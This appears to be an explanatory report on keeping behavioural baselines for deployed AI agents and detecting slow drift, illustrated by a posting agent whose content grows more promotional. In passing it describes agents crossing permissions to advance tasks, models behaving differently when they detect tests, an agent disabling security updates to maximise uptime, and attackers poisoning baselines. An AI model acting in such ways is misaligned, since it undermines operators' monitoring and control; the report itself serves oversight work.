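# Behavioural baselines for deployed AI agents and the detection of gradual drift in their content

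## What a behavioural baseline is and how an agent's content can drift

A behavioural baseline is a dated record of how an AI agent behaves, or of how its operators meant it to behave, kept for comparison with later behaviour. The record matters most for agents that publish on their own for months, because their output can change in steps too small for anyone to notice. For example, an agent might write 100 posts a week for an organisation. At launch, 5 are promotional posts that ask the reader to buy, join or sign up for something, and the other 95 report news, explain things and answer readers' questions. Some months later, the weekly number of promotional posts rises to 8, then 11, then 15. None of the 15 looks wrong, since each resembles the 5 that everyone accepted in the first week. Nobody can see the drift by reading one post, because the change is in the promotional share, the fraction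 of posts in a period that a stated rule classes as promotional.

### Agent, baseline and drift

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of "agent". *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used products, uses four working criteria instead of choosing a definition. A system had to work with little supervision, pursue a broad goal over several steps, act on its surroundings through software tools, and handle tasks that nobody had specified in detail. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber-security agencies, starts from an agent's components, which are a language model, external tools, external data, memory and planning workflows.

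The posting agent does only one job, so it might fail the index's test of generality. It can still drift, because it acts repeatedly and parts of its context persist. For the study of drift, a deployed agent is therefore a language model in real use that acts repeatedly through tools, with instructions and usually a memory that persists.

A baseline for such an agent can contain expectations, observations or both. "About 5 promotional posts in 100" is an expectation if someone wrote it down before launch and an observation if someone counted the first month's posts. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026), a simulation study of teams of agents, used the first 20 interactions of each workflow as the baseline. That would be a small sample for the posting agent, whose first 20 posts would contain about one promotional post.

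A companion report on agents within Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) warns that a running agent may no longer behave as it did when its operators approved it, and lists continuous checks against "behavioural baselines" among its example practices. It also says drift detection should run independently of the agent. Independence matters because, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, a model's description of itself comes from the same parameters that may have changed. Asking an agent whether it has become more promotional therefore can't replace keeping a record of its behaviour.

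There is much less agreement on how to set a baseline than on whether to have one. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected practitioners' views at three workshops for the US standards institute NIST. They list setting performance baselines and thresholds as a gap in current practice, and detecting drift as a known barrier.

Drift is a lasting change in the distribution of an agent's outputs or actions, meaning the proportions in which different kinds occur. A temporary change does not count as drift, and neither does a single unusual output or action.

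Random variation has to be accounted for first, because two runs of an unchanged agent already differ. Kaplan cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who also put the same questions to the same version again. Its answers differed 2.8% of the time by one of their figures and 7.0% by the other. If an agent writes 5 promotional posts one week, 7 the next and 4 the week after, chance alone may explain the changes. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) confusingly calls this scatter "baseline behavioural drift" and uses "behavioural drift" for progressive change. It rightly argues for measuring the scatter first, because otherwise nobody can tell whether an intervention had an effect or the measured change was just noise.

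Drift is a lasting change, so a one-off failure doesn't count either. If a broken template makes the agent publish the same discount offer 40 times on a Tuesday, and the next week's count is back at 5, the organisation has had an incident. Drift can also be sudden. A new model version could raise the promotional share from 5% to 12% overnight and keep it there, and people would have a fair chance of spotting that change.

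### What can change while the name stays the same

The organisation in the example thinks of its agent as one thing with one name. At least five things behind that name can change.

The model is the part of an agent that most organisations control least. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and Kaplan points out that providers update their models without changing the names. Kaplan cites Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Two tests cannot show whether the change was sudden or gradual. If a new version of the model more often ended texts with an invitation to act, the posting agent would produce more promotional posts from the same instructions. Changes to the model's settings can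 also affect content. Operators can shorten or switch off a model's step-by-step reasoning to save money, and Kaplan found that this can reveal a shift that the reasoning had kept out of the answers.

People change an agent's instructions by hand, often for good reasons. Someone adds a line in September asking the agent to mention the autumn course where it fits, and the line is still there in March. Goals and metrics can also shift an agent's content, but less visibly. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might disable security updates to avoid reboots. If the organisation scores its posting agent by sign-ups, the agent can raise its score most directly by writing promotional posts.

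Memory and accumulated context can shift an agent's output even when nobody changes the system. Rath describes a loop in which an agent's outputs return as its later inputs, through conversation history or shared memory, so that one needlessly wordy response sets a precedent for the next. A post praising a new product could have the same effect once the agent retrieves it as an example of how to write. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed throughout. Rath gives a similar example to this promotional case, in which a financial analysis agent shifts from language about risk to language about opportunity, and the tone of its reports changes without any instruction. Rath offers this as an example of a type of drift and did not observe it in a working system.

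Much of the material the agent works from comes from its tools and sources. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that web search inserts outside text into the model's context and that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. The warning is mainly about attackers, but ordinary marketing copy enters the context in the same way. If the sites that the posting agent consults carry more vendor announcements, its posts are likely to contain more of the vendors' language.

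The audience is outside the software, but it belongs on the list wherever its reactions reach the agent. *Learning to Make Friends* (2025) simulates a social network whose users are language-model agents, and includes a reward for self-presentation that draws on the positive and negative feedback to an agent's posts. The study does not measure promotion, but the same mechanism would apply. If discount offers get more likes than explanations do, and the likes reach the agent, the feedback favours more offers. Such loops between people and AI systems are another of the gaps that Rao and colleagues report.

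Several of these can change at once, and the weekly count of promotional posts doesn't show which ones did. An operator who wants to find the cause of drift as well as detect it needs dated records of the parts alongside the record of the posts.

### The older meaning of drift

Machine learning researchers used the term "drift" before AI agents existed. Concept drift happens when the world changes and a fixed model's predictions become less accurate. For example, if a shop trains a model on last year's sales and its customers' habits then change, the forecasts get worse even though the model is the same. The shop can detect this fairly directly once it has the true sales figures, because the model's error rate rises. The usual fix is to retrain the model on recent data.

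Neither the detection nor the cure transfers well to the posting agent. The agent's output itself has changed, and the operator will never receive a true figure showing that a post was 12% too promotional. Rath argues more generally that agents' work often has no correct answer available, so monitoring methods from older machine learning fit it poorly. The operator can only compare the posts with earlier output or with a statement of intent. Updating the reference is sensible for a sales forecast, but here it would make the change the operator is looking for part of the reference.

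The two can also mix. Suppose the organisation opens three new courses, so the agent's news feed carries more announcements. The promotional share of its posts rises even though the agent treats each item as before. The published posts have drifted, because their proportions have changed permanently, but the agent's way of responding has stayed the same. An operator can tell the cases apart with a probe set, a fixed list of test inputs sent to the agent at intervals. If the answers to these inputs look as they did at launch but the live posts have become more promotional, the more likely explanation is a change in what the agent receives.

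### Breaking a rule and departing from the past

Some authors use "drift" in another sense. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) applies it to agents that cross a stated permission during a task, so it compares their behaviour with a written boundary, not with their own past behaviour. Three language models, acting as judges, reviewed 600 runs with such violations and classed 85.4% of the first violations as instrumental, meaning that the step advanced the task and there was no competing sign of a simple error. In a companion attempt to sort the failures by reason, the judges agreed little better than chance.

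Drifting from past behaviour and breaking a rule can each happen without the other, so an organisation that checks for only one will miss cases of the other. Suppose the organisation has a written limit of 10 promotional posts a week. An agent that goes from 5 to 9 over the spring has nearly doubled its promotional posts without breaking the rule. An agent that publishes 12 every week from the start breaks the rule each week but has not drifted, and a baseline drawn from its first month would record 12 as normal. The monitoring categories of Rao and colleagues reflect a similar division, with one for whether a system continues to work as intended and another for whether it adheres to regulations and directives.

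A departure from past behaviour is not necessarily a fault. An organisation may legitimately publish more promotion during a fundraising season, or because it decided in April that 5 posts a week were too few and told the agent so. Rath defines agent drift as a "progressive degradation" of behaviour. That is reasonable for a router that starts sending work to the wrong specialist, but drift in published content is not always harmful. A baseline can show that the promotional share has tripled since launch, but it is up to the people responsible to judge whether they wanted that. They may then correct the agent or adopt a newly dated baseline. In practice, organisations often have no process for responding to an alarm. One participant in the NIST workshops found it unclear what the plan was once a monitor had flagged an anomaly.

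### What each kind of evidence can show

Published proposals, such as the Singapore report, show what informed people recommend and where they agree, but not whether the recommended checks work. Singapore AISI describes the companion report's findings as exploratory. Studies of measurement methods test how accurately a rule, a classifier or another language model can label a post as promotional. Taking those labels as given, we can use statistical theory to calculate how large a change a certain number of posts will reveal, and how many false alarms to expect before then, provided the theory's assumptions about the posts hold.

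Controlled experiments provide the best evidence about causes because the experimenter changes one thing and holds the rest constant, but they show little about how often the cause operates outside the laboratory. Kaplan used two small open models, deliberately induced the drift by further training, and tested in a chat format. The paper states all of these as limits. Simulations need even more caution. In Rath's simulation, drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, but that number follows from the simulation's assumptions and is not an estimate for any real agent. The study is more useful as a list of things to measure.

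Observing agents in use, such as the AI agents that ran radio stations for six months, can show that their content changes over time. The model, the memory and the audience may all have changed in the same period, though, which makes the cause hard to isolate. Audits and incident reports can sometimes identify the cause, since they may document what changed inside a system and when. But they are a skewed sample. A participant in the workshops of Rao and colleagues complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, and an agent that goes from 5 promotional posts a week to 15 is unlikely to make the news. A shortage of reported cases is therefore weak evidence that such drift is rare.

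## How expected behaviour is recorded: published proposals and current practice

There is no agreement on what a baseline for an AI agent should contain. Practitioners told Rao and colleagues that they had no standards to monitor against and that it was often unclear what to monitor. Most published proposals come from security and cloud operations, so they cover tool calls and error rates in detail but barely cover the text an agent publishes. Together, they still provide most of the parts of a usable record for the agent that writes 100 posts a week.

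### What goes into the record

The record should start with a short statement, written before launch, of the agent's purpose and limits. The organisation might write that the agent reports news, explains things and answers readers' questions, and that about 5 posts in 100 should be promotional, with a maximum of 10 promotional posts a week. Observation can't replace this statement. Sharif (2026) proposes a framework for monitoring agents in *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)*, but concedes that it cannot detect an agent that is malicious from the start and never leaves its baseline. Amazon Web Services, in *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection*, adds that a system's performance in use may differ from the criteria for its release. It therefore makes sense to record the target and the first measured value side by side.

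The record also needs the exact version of each part of the agent. For the instructions, memory files and tool settings, that means a dated copy and a hash, which is a short string computed from a file's contents. Changing one character of a file produces a different hash, so an operator can check in seconds whether the instructions have changed since launch, then use the copy to see what changed. Memory files change every day in normal use, so a new hash there means little. Weekly copies are more useful, because someone can later search them for the week in which promotional posts began to accumulate.

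An operator can't hash the weights of a model that a provider hosts. For *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models*, Claire Nicholson recorded a hosted OpenAI model's dated version name, maximum answer length and temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. She couldn't see how the provider batched requests or sampled words. Most operators can record only these three details, and a matching version name doesn't prove that the model is the same.

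Sharif also requires a signed, dated log entry whenever someone deploys code, updates a dependency or changes the model version. If the agent's behaviour then shifts abruptly and the log has no such entry, the monitoring software treats the shift as a warning sign.

Each measure in the record needs a mean, a spread and a sample size. Suppose the organisation finds 20 promotional posts among the first 400, a share of 5%. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of underlying rates that fit the count, runs from about 3% to 8%. With one promotional post among the first 20, the share is also 5%, but the interval runs from about 1% to 24%, and almost any later value would be compatible with it. The spread helps in judging single weeks. If posts are independent of one another, a steady rate of 5% produces weekly counts with a standard deviation of about 2.2, so 3 or 7 promotional posts in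 a week would both be ordinary. Real posts may come in bunches, for example around a course launch, so the organisation should record both the observed and the calculated spread. A participant in the workshops of Rao and colleagues complained that people doing monitoring ignore uncertainty altogether.

### Probe sets and live samples

The counts above come from a live sample, a random selection of what the agent published in real use. At 100 posts a week the organisation can label every post, using a written rule for what counts as promotional. It should keep the posts as well as the labels, because if someone later improves the rule, the old posts will have to be relabelled before the old counts can be compared with new ones.

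A live sample shows what readers received, including the effects of changes in the news feed or the audience, but it contains few rare cases. A complaint about a faulty product might reach the agent twice a year, and comparing two cases with two others shows little.

The operator can use a probe set to put that complaint to the agent 20 times in an afternoon. The inputs are the same each time, so a lasting change in the answers has to come from the agent or the software around it. An operator can also run the probes before a new model version goes live, when there are no live posts to count. But a probe set covers only the situations its designers thought of, and it doesn't show what inputs the agent now receives. Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, as Rao and colleagues note, so they may behave differently in tests.

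If the operator runs the probes only on a fresh copy of the agent with its launch memory, the answers will look fine even when months of accumulated posts have made the working agent more promotional. Running the same probes on a copy with the current memory exposes the difference. The operator should use copies in both cases because probing the working agent would add the probes to its memory.

The table shows the pattern to expect when a single change makes posts more promotional. Real cases can be less clear, because vendor announcements that arrive through the feed may also be stored in memory.

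| What changed | Probes with launch memory | Probes with current memory | Live sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider updated the model | Shift | Shift | Shift |
| Someone edited the instructions | Shift | Shift | Shift |
| Promotional posts accumulated in memory | No shift | Shift | Shift |
| The news feed carries more vendor announcements | No shift | No shift | Shift |
| The agent handles a rare request differently | Shift, if a probe covers it | Shift, if a probe covers it | Too few cases to tell |

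The hashes separate the top two rows, since an edit changes the hash of the instructions and a model update doesn't.

### Why each probe needs many answers

Suppose an unchanged agent answers a certain probe with a promotional post 15% of the time. If the operator collects one answer at launch and another six months later, exactly one of the two will be promotional about a quarter of the time (2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.255). Across 40 such probes, the operator would see about ten false signs of change.

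In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson tested how much answers vary in two small models, gpt-4o-mini through OpenAI's service and llama3.1-8b on a local machine. The main set had 100 prompts, 20 in each of five categories that ranged from loose requests for advice to tasks with strict constraints. Nicholson ran each prompt 30 times on each model. Some runs repeated the prompt exactly, some used a reworded version, and some fed the previous answer back in with the next prompt.

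Setting the temperature to 0, a common way to get repeatable answers, did not make them fully repeatable. With exact repeats, the number of distinct answers divided by the number of runs was 0.24 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.09 for llama3.1-8b, or about seven and three different texts in 30 runs. These texts were mostly similar. Their average word overlap (the words two answers share divided by all the words in either) was 0.89 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.97 for llama3.1-8b. At a temperature of 0.7, nearly every run of either model produced a new text, and the overlap fell to about 0.5.

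The other two kinds of run show how probe sets should be handled. Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning raised the fraction of distinct answers at temperature 0 from 0.24 to 0.57 for gpt-4o-mini, and from 0.09 to 0.27 for llama3.1-8b. An operator should therefore keep the exact wording of probes fixed, and collect a new set of launch answers after even a helpful correction. Feeding answers back at a temperature of 0.7 made them more alike, with overlap rising from 0.52 to 0.71 for one model and from 0.47 to 0.63 for the other. If the agent can see its earlier answers when a probe is repeated, the results will understate its normal spread, and later variation will look like drift. The operator should therefore reset the memory before every answer.

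These numbers measure only differences in wording, so a harmless paraphrase counts as a difference. Nicholson gives no estimate of how often an answer would change from informative to promotional, and tested only small models, in May and June 2025. Each organisation has to measure the noise floor, the difference to expect between two samples when nothing has changed, on its own agent and with its own labelling rule. Spreading the repeats over several days is sensible, because Nicholson cites earlier work in which hidden optimisations in hosted services added variation.

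### The Agent Stability Index

Rath proposes the most detailed list of measures, the Agent Stability Index. It combines twelve of them in four weighted groups.

| Group | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of answers to equivalent inputs; stability of the reasoning steps; match between confidence and accuracy |
| Tool usage | 0.25 | Choice of tools; order of tool calls; settings passed to the tools |
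| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | Rate of agreement; messages needed to hand over a task; how far agents keep to their own kinds of task |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Variation in output length; new types of error; how often humans intervene |

For the similarity of answers, Rath turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers built so that texts of similar meaning lie close together, and takes the cosine of the angle between two of them:

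$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction. This measure comes closest to assessing published content, but a post that explains a course and a post that sells it can be very similar in topic and vocabulary. Rath suspects that embeddings are less sensitive than human judges to subtle changes of meaning.

The choice of tools uses the chi-squared statistic, which in its simplest form compares the observed number of calls to each tool, *O*, with the number expected from the baseline, *E*:

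$$\chi^2=\sum_i\frac{(O_i-E_i)^2}{E_i}$$

Suppose the operator expects, from the baseline, 120 web searches, 40 archive lookups and 40 image requests in 200 calls, and the agent makes 90, 40 and 70. The chi-squared statistic is 7.5 + 0 + 22.5 = 30. If the calls are independent, chance alone would push it above 6 only about one time in twenty. However, Rath compares tool use "across sliding windows", and if each window is compared with the one just before it, the comparison will mostly miss slow change.

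The measure of output length has the simplest formula, the standard deviation of the lengths divided by their mean. Rath intends it to detect growing wordiness, but it misses growth that lengthens every post by the same proportion. If posts average 180 words with a standard deviation of 45, the value is 0.25. If every post doubles in length, the mean becomes 360 and the standard deviation 90, so the value is still 0.25. The baseline record should therefore include the mean length too.

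To combine the twelve, Rath rescales each measure to run from 0 to 1, with 1 for perfect stability, and averages the three in each group:

$$\text{ASI}=0.30\,\bar C+0.25\,\bar T+0.25\,\bar I+0.20\,\bar B$$

*C*, *T*, *I* and *B* stand for the four groups in the order of the table. Rath computes the index over rolling windows of 50 interactions and considers drift detected when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

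Averaging the measures hides a failure in any one of them. If one measure of response consistency drops to 0 and the other eleven stay perfect, the index falls by 0.10, to 0.90, which triggers no alarm. The posting agent could likewise become entirely promotional without triggering one, especially as none of the twelve measures counts promotional posts. A quarter of the weight goes to coordination between agents, which is irrelevant to a single agent. The weights are Rath's own choice, and Rath applied them only to 847 simulated workflows. An organisation would do better to watch its few important measures separately than to rely on the index.

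### Guidance from NIST, Amazon and an internet draft

The closest thing to official guidance is a NIST publication by Rao and colleagues, which sets no rules. It draws on workshops held in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. Several of the problems it lists make a standard baseline hard to write. The right measures depend on the use, reliable reference answers are scarce, and tracking a system for months costs money that organisations would rather spend elsewhere. Workshop participants wanted thresholds, but the publication proposes no numbers for them.

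AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* is more specific. It recommends collecting two to four weeks of data for each agent before monitoring begins, including its choice of tools, its task completion rate and how often it passes a case to a human. For the posting agent, that would be 200 to 400 posts, which is a reasonable start. It also recommends human review for unusual behaviour and automated investigation for unusual response times or error rates. After launch, AWS recommends a rolling baseline, updated weekly for agents that people are still changing and monthly or less often for stable ones, and suggests using its own monitoring product. AWS's more general guidance for AI systems leans towards a fixed baseline. It describes comparing later data with a reference drawn from the first production data, including busy periods and seasonal variation.

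AEBA is one security specialist's proposal, and its requirements are not binding, although its format suggests a higher standing. It is an internet draft, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF's page for the April 2026 version lists Sharif's text as an individual draft with no stream, so no working group had adopted it. The August version is an independent submission with an intended status of "informational", and it expires on 27 February 2027.

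Unlike the Amazon guidance, Sharif's proposal requires monitoring software to compare behaviour with both a short-term and a long-term baseline, and treats a large gap between the two as a warning. Sharif recommends a rolling window of 24 hours for the first and 90 days for the second. The design is meant to counter "baseline poisoning", in which an attacker changes an agent's behaviour in small steps until later misconduct looks normal. Drift without an attacker would have the same effect on a rolling baseline.

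The other idea is the peer group, a set of agents that share a purpose or role. If the organisation runs five posting agents and one becomes more promotional, the other four provide a reference that the drifting agent has not influenced. The comparison fails when something affects the whole group. If the provider updates their shared model, all five could become more promotional, and each would still look normal beside its peers.

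The minimum contents of an AEBA baseline include the rate and mix of events, the number of different tools used, the cost per task and the concentration of payments among recipients. None of these measures content. If the posting agent tripled its promotional share while making the same number of tool calls at the same cost, a complete AEBA record would show no change. However, Sharif allows extra fields, so an operator could add the promotional share.

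### How many teams have a baseline

Many security teams say they don't have a working baseline. *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents* (Geller, 2026) reports that 46% of security professionals surveyed by Abnormal AI said they were unable to establish safe baselines for agent activity. *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports from the same survey that nearly half of respondents called their organisations "not at all effective" at establishing and maintaining such baselines, while about two in five called them very or extremely effective. Surprisingly few gave an answer in between, and respondents may have interpreted the question quite differently from one another. In a separate question, roughly half reported keeping baselines for AI agents, compared with 76.2% for user sign-ins.

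Abnormal AI sells software that builds behavioural baselines for agents, so it benefits from the finding that companies struggle to build their own. The survey also drew on people who look for intruders and stolen data. One security chief described AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine, where a team could see the network traffic without knowing which agent had caused it. The posting agent is easier to follow because it publishes everything under one name. But a security team could have an excellent baseline of its sign-ins and tool calls while nobody knew what share of its posts was promotional.

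Written limits seem to be more common than measured baselines. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, 66% of respondents said they had clear guardrails on what their agents may do. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap between this 66% and the other survey's figure of roughly half is only suggestive. It is still plausible, because an organisation can write a limit in an afternoon but needs weeks of data for a baseline.

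### When the record goes out of date

According to AWS, it is a mistake to set a baseline once at deployment and never update it. Normal behaviour changes as an agent matures, so a fixed baseline will "eventually flag every day as anomalous", and people will learn to ignore the alarms. The launch period can also be unrepresentative. The agent's memory is nearly empty, staff are still adjusting its instructions, and a baseline recorded over four weeks in February would miss seasonal activity such as autumn fundraising.

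A launch record does go stale, but updating it automatically would hide slow drift. Suppose the number of promotional posts rises steadily from 5 to 15 a week over 50 weeks, an increase of 0.2 each week. Each new week is then only half a post above the average of the previous four, a difference too small to detect because random weekly variation is several times larger. Compared with the launch record, the final week is 10 posts higher. Sharif's draft doesn't specify whether its 90-day baseline moves with time. If it does, each week would be only about 1.4 posts above the average of the previous 13, which is still within the usual variation.

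An organisation can keep both a rolling reference and a fixed one. A rolling reference is good at showing sudden changes, such as a broken template, and adapts to ordinary variation. A fixed reference shows the accumulated change since a known date. When the fixed reference no longer describes what the organisation wants, someone should replace it deliberately and record the reason. For example, if a policy approved in April still sets off an alarm every week, nobody has updated the reference to include it.

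The published proposals give little guidance on who may approve a replacement baseline. AWS leaves updating to software, and Sharif requires signatures on baselines that parties exchange but doesn't specify who approves a new one. For the posting agent, the person responsible for what the organisation publishes should decide, and someone whose results don't depend on sign-ups should also sign. The agent should have no write access to the record, because it could otherwise change the baseline people use to judge it.

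The evidence for replacing a baseline should include an explanation of the change as well as new numbers. "The share is now 9%" only describes drift, and accepting it as a reason would allow any drift to become the new baseline. An acceptable reason would be that the organisation decided to promote its courses more, edited the instructions on a certain date and then saw the share settle near the new target. The new baseline needs a sample as large as the old one. The operator should also run the old probes on the new version, so that the two records have at least one measurement in common.

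Organisations have to keep old versions of the baseline. Three replacements might raise the expected number of posts from 5 to 7, then 9, then 12, with each step looking modest to the person who approves it. Only a comparison with version 1 shows that the number has more than doubled. Old copies of the instructions and memory also let an investigator restore and test an earlier version of the agent. Sharif requires long-term baselines to survive changes of cryptographic keys and of custodian. This rule is sensible for smaller organisations too, where the record may otherwise be lost when one employee leaves.

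### A sample record for the posting agent

All entries are invented. The intervals assume independent posts.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | Posting agent, baseline version 1, 2 February to 1 March 2026 |
| Purpose | Report news, explain things, answer readers' questions |
| Target and limit | About 5 promotional posts in 100; no more than 10 a week |
| Model | Hosted; provider's version of 15 January 2026; temperature 0.7; maximum 512 tokens (word pieces) per answer |
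| Instructions | Version 1.0; copy on file; hash 7b1e… |
| Memory | Empty at launch; dated copy every Sunday |
| Tools | Web search, post archive, image tool, publishing tool; settings on file; hash 41d9… |
| Labelling rule | Version 1: the post asks the reader to buy, join or sign up |
| Live sample | All 400 posts, with texts and labels on file |
| Promotional share | 20 of 400 (5.0%); 95% interval 3.3% to 7.6%; weekly counts 5, 7, 4, 4; standard deviation 1.4 observed, 2.2 expected from chance |
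| Post length | Mean 180 words; standard deviation 45; 400 posts |
| Probe set | Version 1; 40 inputs; hash c20a…; 20 answers to each, over five days, with a memory reset before every answer |
| Promotional answers to probes | 48 of 800 (6.0%); daily counts 9, 11, 8, 10, 10 out of 160; standard deviation 1.1; two probes about new courses account for 32 of the 48 |
| Routine checks | Label all posts weekly; run the probes monthly, once with launch memory and once with current memory |
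| Known gaps | No fundraising season in the sample; no probe in a language other than English |
| Changes since launch | None |
| Approval | Head of publishing, and one colleague with no sign-up targets |
| Access | The agent cannot read or edit this record |
| Replacement | Needs both signatures, a written reason, 400 newly labelled posts and a run of the version 1 probes; version 1 stays on file |

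## Measuring promotional content and other shifts in text

To compare this month's posts with the launch record, the organisation has to score each post. Under the rule in the sample record, a post scores 1 if it asks the reader to buy, join or sign up and 0 if it doesn't. The rule is quick to apply, but it misses a post that praises the autumn course for 180 words and never asks anyone to book. An agent could publish more and more posts like this while its measured share of promotional posts stayed at 5%.

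### A written rule with grades

*propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller rule. "Commercial bias" is one of 18 properties in its scheme for sorting the documents that developers use to train language models. The rater assigns one of five grades based on whether the tone is objective or promotional, whether the main purpose is to inform or to sell, whether the text mentions alternatives and drawbacks, and how openly it calls on the reader to act. The example posts below are invented.

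| Grade | Meaning | Example from the posting agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | No commercial influence | Explains how student loans work |
| Minimal | Mentions products or services but stays objective | Compares three evening courses, with the drawbacks of each |
| Moderate | Mixes useful information with some promotion | Gives revision tips, then recommends the organisation's course |
| Heavy | Mostly promotion, with some information | A "guide to choosing a course" in which the organisation's course wins on every point |
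| Pure marketing | Exists only to sell | Announces a discount and a deadline |

To calculate a promotional share from these grades, the organisation has to choose a cutoff, for example by counting only the top two grades. It should keep the grades as well, because the average grade can rise while the share stays the same. If 30 of the 95 ordinary posts move from "none" to "moderate", the feed becomes noticeably more commercial, but the share is still 5%.

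Idahl and colleagues trained three small models to apply the scheme and tested them on 3,000 documents, with labels from Google's Gemini-3-Pro as the reference. For graded properties they measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

$$\kappa=1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}E_{ij}},\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{(i-j)^2}{(k-1)^2}$$

Here *O* is the number of documents that received grade *i* from one labeller and grade *j* from the other, *E* is the number expected if the two had graded independently, and *k* is the number of grades. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Confusing "none" with "pure marketing" carries 16 times the weight of confusing "none" with "minimal".

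The largest of the three models scored 0.779. This is an average over 17 properties that mixes kappa with two other measures, so it is not the agreement on commercial bias alone. Idahl and colleagues did not check the labels against human judgement. They acknowledge that their models and the reference model may make the same mistakes, which would inflate the agreement.

Before launch, the organisation can run its own check by having two colleagues label the same posts separately. Raw agreement is misleading when promotion is rare. If each colleague marks 5 of 100 posts as promotional and they pick entirely different ones, they still agree on 90 posts, but kappa is about −0.05. They would have no shared idea of what "promotional" means, a problem that software could not fix.

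### Test data from advertisements in AI answers

Much of the recent evidence on automatic labelling comes from a related problem, finding advertisements in the answers of AI search engines. *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search* (2024) describes how researchers built test data by collecting real answers and having a language model insert advertisements into some of them. They recorded exactly which characters the model added. A larger version of the dataset, Webis Generated Native Ads 2025, has 44,727 answers, of which 13,996 contain an inserted advertisement.

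The labels record whether someone inserted an advertisement, which isn't quite the same as whether the text is promotional. In an example from Touché's *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2026*, a user asks for a cheap cold-brew coffee maker. The original answer recommends three branded machines and the inserted text praises a bottle from a tea company, but only the bottle counts as an advertisement. The posting agent is a harder case because nobody inserts its promotion, and its tone may simply get warmer.

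Three numbers describe how well an instrument does on such data. The hit rate, or recall, is the fraction of real advertisements it flags. The false-positive rate is the fraction of ordinary texts it flags by mistake. Precision is the fraction of flagged texts that really are advertisements. Researchers often combine precision and recall into one score:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

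### Word counts, classifiers and judge models

The table compares four instruments an operator could use. The last column matters most for a baseline because it lists what can cause a false report of drift.

| Instrument | Catches | Misses | What can move the reading when promotion hasn't changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of words, links and brand names | Discount offers, stock phrases, links to the booking page | Praise in ordinary words | A new course in the news; a new house style |
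| Trained classifier | Promotion that resembles its training examples | Unfamiliar styles of promotion | A change in the agent's formatting or phrasing |
| Judge model | One-sidedness and selling purpose, if its instructions describe them | Whatever its instructions leave vague | An update to the judge or an edit to its instructions |
| Distance between embeddings | Large shifts of any kind | Small changes in the promotional share | New topics; a different sample size |

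Counting works well for long comparisons because anyone can recount the launch posts in three years' time and get the same answer. The organisation can also search for its own course names and the address of its booking page, which a general advertisement detector doesn't have.

General lists of promotional words are poor at detecting advertisements. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) first tried the words that an established dictionary tags as positive or overstated, which did worse than random guessing. The 200 words most strongly associated with advertisements in the training data did better, but still worse than every trained classifier in the study.

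Word and style counts can also detect change without anyone specifying what to look for. In *You've Changed* (2025), Dima, Foulds and colleagues compared texts by features such as length, sentiment, the proportion of long words and how predictable the texts were to GPT-2, an older model. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. When they compared two halves of an unchanged model's output, the test gave no false alarm on predictability for any of the five models. They then replaced part of one model's output with its successor's. With 22,000 texts in each sample, the same test missed a replacement of 1% but detected a difference of four percentage points. The posting agent would need more than four years to write 22,000 posts, and a positive result would not show whether its posts had become more promotional.

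A trained classifier learns from labelled examples. Al Bouhairi and Alhamzeh (2025), in *Pirate Passau at Touché*, compared several on the data that teams received before an advertisement-detection competition. A small language model fine-tuned for the task reached an F1 score of 0.97. A simpler method, which weights words by how distinctive they are and passes the weights to a set of decision trees, reached 0.85. Ready-made embeddings with the same kind of decision trees reached only 0.61, probably because an embedding mostly reflects what a text is about.

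The competition then used new test data, with answers from more search engines and advertisements inserted by more language models. Of the 6,748 answers, 2,055 contained advertisements. *Overview of Touché 2025* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier that had scored 0.97 scored 0.408 on this data, lower than the 0.467 it would have scored by labelling every answer as an advertisement. The best entry scored 0.773. A classifier that the organisers trained on new data matching the test set had a precision of 95.3% and a hit rate of 97.9%. The task was therefore feasible, but most of the entries had learned what advertisements looked like in the older data.

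Heineking and colleagues tested this weakness. They kept the answers and products the same but had newer language models write the advertisements, using open or hidden promotion and emotional or factual appeals. The table gives hit rates for the original advertisements and for the newer models' hidden, factual ones.

| Classifier | Original advertisements | Hidden, factual, newer models |
|---|---|---|
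| Decision trees on words | 91.4% | 43.0% |
| MiniLM, judging pairs of sentences | 93.8% | 62.7% |
| ModernBERT, labelling each word or word piece | 99.8% | 98.9% |

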